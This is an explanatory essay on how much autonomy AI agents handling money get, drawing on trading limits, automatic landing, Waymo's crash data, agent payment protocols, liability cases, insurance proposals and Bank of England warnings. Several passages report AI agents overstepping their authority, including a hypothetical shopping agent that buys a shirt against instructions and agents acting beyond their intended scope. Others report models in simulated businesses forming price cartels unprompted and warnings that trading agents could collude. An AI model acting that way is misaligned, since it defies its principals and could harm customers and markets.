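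### Trading inside price limits

In conventional algorithmic trading, a person sets an order or a strategy, and a program decides when to trade, in what amounts and at what price. Brokers' systems must reject orders that exceed preset limits. European rules also require a kill function, which can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. This function can't reverse completed trades, so the firm may still hold shares it doesn't want.

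After the flash crash, American exchanges added price limits. For most of the day, shares in large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule stops the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. This rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time.

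Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of the shares they held, partly because the pauses kept traders from closing the gap as they normally would, by buying the funds and selling the underlying shares.

A mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 shows the difference between a limit that blocks an order and a warning that a trader can dismiss. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. British regulators found that the bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, and the other $189 billion went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

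### Landing an aircraft

An airliner's autopilot can land the plane on a suitable runway by following radio signals down to the ground, raising the nose before touchdown and keeping the aircraft on the centre line. British European Airways first landed passengers this way in 1965. Pilots still land by hand most of the time and use the automatic system mainly in fog.

The response to a failure during an automatic landing depends on how close the aircraft is to the runway. *AC 120-28D* (1999), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines an "alert height". If a backup component fails above that height, the crew abandon the landing and climb away. Below it, continuing may be safest. A fail-operational system can then complete the landing with its remaining parts, under the definition used by DINACIA, Uruguay's aviation authority.

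When British engineers developed automatic landing, they aimed for no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. Showing this by testing alone would have taken about 30 million landings without a fatal accident, so they relied on redundancy. If an aircraft has three independent control channels, each of which fails once in 10,000 landings, and any two can outvote a faulty third, the chance that at least two fail in the same landing is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or one in 33 million.

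This calculation works only if the channels fail independently. Three copies of the same language model would tend to share mistakes.

Automatic landing also needs the right conditions on the ground. In 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was landing automatically in Munich when a departing aircraft disturbed the radio signal, and the 777 ran off the runway. Nobody was hurt. In fog, the airport would have kept other aircraft clear of the signal, but the weather was good enough that it wasn't doing so. Pilots still supervise automatic airline landings. *AIM Decoded*, Angle of Attack's guide to FAA advice, tells them to check that nothing rules out an automatic landing and to stay ready to take over.

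Garmin Autoland can land a small aircraft when nobody on board is able to fly. It was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The plane landed safely near Denver. One success is too little evidence to estimate the failure rate, so trust in the system still depends mostly on the tests that regulators required before certifying it. An owner can accept this limited evidence more easily because the alternative may be an aircraft that nobody on board can fly.

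### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The passenger chooses the destination, and the car decides how to get there, when to brake and when to change lanes. In a confusing situation, it can request information from a remote worker, and it can pull over if it can't continue.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 instead of the 58 expected with human drivers.

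The benefit varies by type of crash. These are the main types of crash in which someone was injured:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
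| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

These counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo can do least to prevent crashes in which another driver rear-ends its car, which probably explains the smaller reduction in the second row. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and judged that Waymo could not have prevented most of them.

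The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic data for the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

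*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a smaller independent study, also found a clear benefit. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Human drivers leave many such crashes unreported, so the true difference may be larger.

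The results were less even across cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting towards busy streets probably widens the gap.

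Waymo's record also doesn't show that the rest of the industry is safe. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

### What the crash rates leave out

There isn't yet enough evidence to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says it will take about a billion miles to know how Waymo compares. At the national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths, so even a large difference could be due to chance. Waymo agrees that it can't yet report on deaths separately.

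Koopman also notes that most of the data come from places with fairly good driving conditions. SFist (2026) reported that in May 2026 Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. Withdrawing the cars was the safe choice, but it makes the crash rates weak evidence of how the cars perform in the worst weather, when people may still have to travel.

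The average human driver is also a low standard in some ways, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers but lacks data on how far they drive. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's miles in the state carry no passenger, which leaves fewer people in the car to injure. Empty cars can't explain most of the benefit, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and that measure doesn't depend on passengers.

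A self-driving car can have a low crash rate overall and still be dangerous in one situation. The Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, including one while a student was crossing the street. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations known to the federal car-safety regulator happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman judges Waymo to be far worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses.

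Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In November, after freeway service had resumed, three Waymo cars entered another closure near San Francisco. California then barred the company from freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* adds that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

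Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that nobody was hurt in those closures and that Waymo also paused freeway driving in other states. The cars kept driving on city streets, where their record is strong. Regulators can restrict a driverless taxi this way because its authority to drive can be limited by road and place.

### When simple rules beat experts

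The case for automation predates today's AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as which students would do well and which prisoners would break parole. The rules matched or beat the experts in all but one study.

William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. More experience did not narrow the experts' gap in accuracy.

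Part of the reason is consistency. A rule that gives 30% of the weight to exam results does so for every applicant, while an expert may weigh them differently later the same day. Current AI agents are also poor at being consistent, so the research supports replacing some human decisions with fixed formulas more than it supports replacing them with agents.

A rule also has to fit the facts. Researchers build statistical rules from past cases with known outcomes, whereas Michigan's fraud software treated people who didn't respond as guilty. Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule even a good formula. For example, a formula might predict that someone will go to the cinema on Friday without accounting for the leg they have just broken. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often.

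### Why people may doubt machines too much

People can reject an algorithm even after watching it outperform them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In most of their experiments, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do. They then chose whether to tie their bonus to their own predictions or a statistical model's. Participants who had seen the model's earlier predictions, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were.

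The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Reactions to driverless cars may follow this pattern. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety offices, warning against "overreactions caused by a single viral video".

Some of this caution is sensible outside the laboratory. A fault in Waymo's software can affect every car that runs it, whereas we can infer little about other drivers from one person's mistake. Participants in the experiments also had good evidence that the model was better, and nobody has similar evidence for an agent in charge of a company's bank account. But people aren't always averse to algorithms. In a 2019 study, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

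Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. Giving people a little control may therefore make them accept a system without improving its results much. This is useful for a company selling a good system, but it is risky if the system is bad.

### Could an agent with a bank account qualify?

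The systems that work without individual approval mostly have five features in common: a narrow task, limited losses, a safe way to stop, quick feedback and a long record. This list comes from successful cases, so a system with all five may still fail. But the earlier failures fit the pattern, since Knight Capital's router had a narrow task but no cap on its losses, and Robodebt's officials ignored the feedback they got.

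An agent with open-ended control fails the first condition by definition. A fraud model can only accept, refuse or query a payment, and a Waymo car can't change its passenger's destination. A company could divide its finances into narrow jobs, such as paying approved suppliers or moving spare cash between two accounts. An agent could then earn authority over each job separately, as Utah is letting an AI do with acne prescriptions, but it would no longer have open-ended control.

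An owner can limit losses by giving the agent a separate account with a small balance. But if the agent can borrow, sign contracts or agree prices with competitors, the owner may end up owing far more than the account ever held, so the owner would have to withhold those powers too. The harm from an aircraft or taxi crash can't be capped in the same way, which is why aircraft and taxis need much stronger evidence that crashes are rare.

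Whether an agent can be stopped safely also depends largely on design. A bank can freeze the agent's account, and most bills can wait a day. Stopping is harder halfway through a series of linked actions, such as selling one investment to pay for another. Accounting software outside the model could trigger the stop, for instance when the day's payments reach twice the usual amount.

An agent can get quick feedback on routine payments if software compares each one with an order and a delivery record. But with larger decisions, the owner may not know for years whether a lease was a good idea or whether good investment returns came from skill. No design can make those results arrive sooner, though people who make such decisions have the same problem.

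A long record is the condition that agents are furthest from meeting. Consumer agents that can spend money have existed for only a short time, and companies keep replacing the models inside them. Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software, but they all did the same job, and the company tests each new version before release. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company has also tried "end-to-end" neural networks, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, and decided not to rely on them alone for safety. Owners can infer less from a general-purpose agent's record, because how it pays invoices is little evidence of how it would negotiate a loan. To build a comparable record, agent companies would have to publish their agents' errors and total number of actions for each kind of job.

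## Who sets the limits, and who pays when an agent errs?

The companies that build and use agents set most of the limits themselves, usually by letting an agent take only a few steps and giving it little access. When an agent makes a mistake within those limits, whoever put it to work tends to bear the loss, but courts have hardly begun to test how the law applies to purchases made by agents.

### How companies restrict their agents

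*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in December 2025) reports what builders let their agents do, based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners. It focuses on the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 respondents in this group who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten before a person stepped in, and 47% said it took fewer than five.

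Having an agent work in short runs, with a person checking its work after each one, is a simple way to cope with imperfect reliability. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time, compared with 37% for 100 steps. The benefit depends on the person catching the mistakes.

Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It chooses how to do each part but can't change the overall aim. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, where its changes had to pass automatic tests before going live.

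Other teams limited what the agent could access or change. An agent that investigated software faults had read-only access, so it wrote a report and left the repair to an engineer. Some agents could change things only in a sandbox, where fixed rules checked the result. Another could open only the files that the employee using it could open. About half of the surveyed agents served a company's own staff, who can spot an error before it reaches a customer.

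Builders seem to impose these restrictions mainly because they doubt that the agents will work. When asked for their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

The percentages are rough because the survey drew only 60 answers, many of them from people in the researchers' own professional networks. Chance alone could move the 68% by about 12 points either way. The study ended in November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, so companies may have loosened their limits since. It records what builders chose to do but doesn't measure how many losses the restrictions prevented.

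### What a payment limit can and cannot stop

Payment companies are building similar restrictions for agents that shop. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a customer who is present approves a particular basket of goods. A customer who will be away signs an "Intent Mandate" in advance, which sets conditions for what the agent may buy. In Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, the customer also signs the conditions. The agent then gives the payment network and the shop separate proofs, so each sees only the details it needs to check.

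Luitel proposes adding a task reference, a random identifier included in every request and kept in each company's records. The agent's provider would turn the customer's request into specific limits, get the customer's approval for them and digitally sign the record. The shop would check the purchase against those limits before taking payment. If the limits ruled out buying, the shop would refuse the sale even if the agent had general access to the customer's account.

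Software can enforce such limits only on things it can check, such as the price, the shop or the date. Suppose a parent tells an agent to buy a child's winter coat for under $80 from either of two shops. The agent finds one for $74 in the right size, but it is thin and the shop doesn't accept returns. The purchase passes every check, but the parent has a coat that nobody wants. The parent could have required a returnable coat, but only by thinking of it beforehand. Strict limits also rule out good purchases, such as a much warmer coat for $81.

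### Why someone else has to answer for an AI

People often quote a 1979 IBM training presentation, which argued that because a computer can't be held accountable, it "must never make a management decision". An AI agent owns nothing, so a court can't collect damages from it, and it has no salary or career to lose. A bookkeeper who sends $40,000 to the wrong account may be unable to repay it, but the risk of being fired gives bookkeepers a reason to check the account number twice.

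This is a good argument for deciding in advance who will pay, but a weaker one for having a person approve every action. Employers are already liable for most mistakes their employees make at work, even though they don't approve each action, and the law could treat a company's AI agents similarly. The people who choose the agent and set its limits would then risk a large bill.

That threat works only if those people can afford the loss and could have done something to prevent it. A household may not be able to afford a $40,000 mistake. The evidence on human reviewers suggests that an employee who has to approve 1,000 payments a day has little real control over the result.

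In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, so that the robots themselves could be liable for damage. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the EU has not created such a status. A robot could pay only with money that someone had set aside for it, so the status would in effect be a compulsory fund, and manufacturers might escape responsibility for any damage the fund couldn't cover.

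### Who pays for a shirt that nobody ordered?

Suppose the customer in Luitel's example disputes the charge for the shirt that the agent bought against instructions. Each company's records may be accurate, and each party has an argument for not paying:

| Party | What it knows | Why it might refuse to pay | How it could have prevented the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The instruction was not to buy | Never agreed to the purchase | Require approval for every payment |
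| Agent's developer | The instruction and the agent's actions | The contract may limit its liability | Block checkout with software outside the model |
| Shop | A valid order came from the customer's account | It filled the order correctly | Check the limits for this task, if the agent sent them |
| Bank | A valid card charge | It processed the payment correctly | Ask the customer to confirm |

The customer's rights depend partly on how they paid. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But a purchase doesn't count as unauthorised if whoever made it had actual or apparent authority, and the shop can argue that an AI agent with access to the account appeared to have it. With debit cards and bank transfers, customers who give someone else access are generally responsible for what that person does until they tell the bank that the person is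 no longer authorised. Lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, and it isn't clear how courts will apply them to AI agents. British and EU shoppers have the simpler option of returning most online purchases within 14 days.

Card networks' rules don't give an obvious answer either. Visa's two tests conflict here, because the customer did not intend to buy but the shop did nothing wrong. If the bank reverses the charge, the shop pays for an error it could not see.

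The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the shirt case, that was probably the developer, which had the instruction and could have blocked the checkout. If the customer had asked for a shirt and then disliked the colour, they could have prevented the problem more easily by naming a colour. If the shop had received a signed rule against buying and ignored it, it should pay.

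In practice, the developer usually writes the contract, and software companies often limit their liability to about what the customer has paid them. If that is a few months' subscription fees, it would cover the shirt but not a $40,000 transfer. AP2 could preserve evidence for a dispute over the loss, but Luitel points out that it doesn't determine who bears it.

### How Air Canada lost an argument about its chatbot

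Liability is clearer when a company's own AI misleads a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after his trip, but the airline refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

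Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

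The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that "the AI acted by itself" is a weak excuse. It is less helpful for the shirt example, because Air Canada ran the website, set the policy and kept the money, so there was only one company to blame. The tribunal also didn't have to decide whether the airline could recover its loss from a software supplier.

A company can't easily get out of purchases its agent makes. Under a uniform law that nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A manufacturer whose agent orders 10,000 unneeded parts may therefore have to pay for them.

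### A plan to insure agents' mistakes

In April 2026, Wenyue Hua and colleagues proposed pricing and insuring the risk that an agent fails, much as banks and builders insure against other failures. Their plan, the Agentic Risk Standard, sets out who holds the money at each stage of a job. Hua, a researcher at Microsoft, explained the reasoning in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), saying that safety research makes failures less likely, "but probability is not a guarantee".

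If the agent is only writing a report, the customer risks no more than the fee. A neutral account, called escrow, holds the fee until an evaluator confirms that the work meets the agreement. A currency exchange is riskier because the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. The customer can therefore buy cover from an underwriter for a premium. The underwriter may also require the agent's provider to put down collateral, which the provider loses if the job fails.

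In the researchers' example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The premium is 20 cents and the collateral is $1. If the agent loses the money, the $1 collateral and $9 from the underwriter cover the loss. The underwriter breaks even if this happens once in 45 jobs.

The pricing rule in their simulation can be written as:

premium = *p* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + *λ*)

Here *p* is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, *M* is the customer's money, *D* is the collateral and *λ* is a markup for costs and profit. The underwriter would charge $72 to insure a $10,000 exchange with an estimated 1% chance of failure, $4,000 of collateral and a 20% markup. If the true chance of failure were 3%, it would pay out an average of $180 for every $72 it collected.

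Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which agents' providers failed 15% of the time on average. When the underwriter knew the true risks and added no markup, customers' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ran out of money. A 10% markup kept it solvent. When the premium was doubled, losses fell by only 24%, because fewer customers bought insurance. An underwriter that couldn't detect any risk charged nothing, attracted 82% of customers and ended about $67,000 in debt.

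The loss figures leave out the premiums customers paid, so they overstate the benefit. Insurance mostly spreads losses among customers, but it also prevented some failures in the simulation, because providers who refused to post collateral sometimes lost the job.

The researchers acknowledge that estimating the risk is the hard part. An underwriter needs failure rates for each kind of job, and a model update can make old figures useless. The underwriter also needs failures to be fairly independent, as they were in the simulation. If 10,000 customers each trusted an agent with $10,000, and each agent had an independent 1% chance of losing it, the losses would total about $1 million and rarely exceed $1.2 million. A faulty update that affected every agent at once could cost $100 million.

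Some losses are also hard to insure under this plan. The evaluator compares the result with the signed agreement, so the thin winter coat would count as a success. Harm to privacy or reputation has no agreed price.

Businesses may already have some insurance against agents' errors without knowing how much it covers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring agents, finds that most of this risk sits in ordinary business policies whose premiums don't account for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. If claims rise, insurers could start to exclude agents from these policies.

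### Which rules apply at the end of 2026

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's best-known rule on human oversight, is not yet in force. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action.

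These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists credit assessment and employment among the uses affected. Some other systems have until 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Even then, the high-risk list doesn't include ordinary shopping or share trading.

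Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law allows it or the person explicitly consents, but it usually has to let the person contest the result and have a human review it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so a lender can't avoid the rule by having an employee follow the score. These protections are for people such as the loan applicant, and don't cover an owner whose own agent wastes money.

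New EU rules on defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, count software as a product. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as money lost on a bad trade.

Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025. Its financial regulators mostly rely on general duties that apply whatever technology a firm uses. Senior managers at banks can face fines or bans if they fail to take reasonable steps to control the areas they run, so there is a named person to hold responsible when an AI system fails. In 2023 the Bank of England issued principles on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The Financial Conduct Authority, the country's other main financial regulator, has warned that banks' race to adopt agents creates new risks for ordinary customers, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for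 regulator* (2025).

The United States also relies largely on older rules, such as the 2010 requirement that brokers control trading risks, which Knight Capital broke. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has begun to address agents directly. According to Lichtenberg, FINRA told firms in its 2026 oversight report to look out for agents acting "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". This warning to brokers would cover the shirt example, but it doesn't entitle customers to compensation.

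A bill introduced in the Senate in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records and let the user revoke their authority. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require records linking the developer, the shop and the payment company. NIST, a federal standards agency, is working on how agents should prove their authority, but has started with agents inside organisations. It may later cover consumer agents that deal with outside companies.

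### Why the Bank of England doubts that people can approve everything

The Bank of England's position changed during 2026. Members of Parliament had accused it of waiting to see what happened with AI. In April, its deputy governor for financial stability rejected this in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) and described existing regulation as flexible and effective. She added that financial firms' use of agents did not yet threaten the whole system, but that this could change quickly.

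By the end of June, Breeden (2026) was more doubtful about the existing rules. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, she said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that depending on a person to approve everything agents do "is unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had considered existing rules sufficient.

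Breeden's point was about speed and volume, not that agents are reliable enough to leave alone. She suggested that firms might need more sophisticated ways to govern agents and assign responsibility. For payments, she wanted answers on how customers consent to a series of purchases and who is liable for a mistaken or fraudulent one. The Treasury planned to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

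The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that payment systems have to produce a definite result every time, whereas an AI model's output can vary. It adds that if agents made many payments that customers later disputed, banks would need enough cash on hand to reverse them.

### What if every agent sells at once?

The Bank also worries that agents could make a market crash worse by reacting to the same news in the same way. An owner's spending limit offers little protection against this, because thousands of agents could each stay within their limits and still overwhelm the market together.

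Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, about ten sell on a typical day, and there is almost no chance that more than 30 do. If they all use the same model and it gives every fund the same answer each day, all 100 sell on about one day in ten and none sell on the other days. Each fund sells equally often in both cases, so a regulator who looked at one fund at a time would see no difference.

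Real agents would fall between these extremes, since firms use different models, data and instructions. Large-scale trading by agents still seems rare. The Bank's July report says trading firms mainly use more autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research and coding. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, about one in 50 uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*.

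The Bank's concern has grown since the summer. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The simulated vending businesses give some reason to take this seriously, because several models formed price cartels without being told to. Two weeks after Hall's warning, the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, both singly and in groups. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) adds that the committee had examined how agents at different institutions might interact.

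To study the danger before it appears in real markets, the Bank is working with other central banks on Project Logos, a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. Breeden hopes it will show which features of an agent's design make it follow the crowd. Researchers could, for example, give half of the agents a different model and measure how much this reduces selling at the same time. As with the war games, the agents may behave differently when real money is at stake.

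One safeguard under study is to give agents public goals, such as keeping the market stable, alongside their other goals. But an agent that holds falling shares for the good of the market may lose money while its rivals sell, so few firms would choose one unless regulators made everyone use it.

Breeden also raised the possibility of a market-wide safeguard that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. It would work as fast as the agents and wouldn't require anyone to understand why they were selling. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash is encouraging, but the pauses of August 2015 kept out buyers as well as sellers. A switch that turned off only AI agents could have the same drawback if some of them were still buying. Regulators would also need to know which orders came from agents, and in its July report the Bank asks whether they currently have enough information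 to step in.
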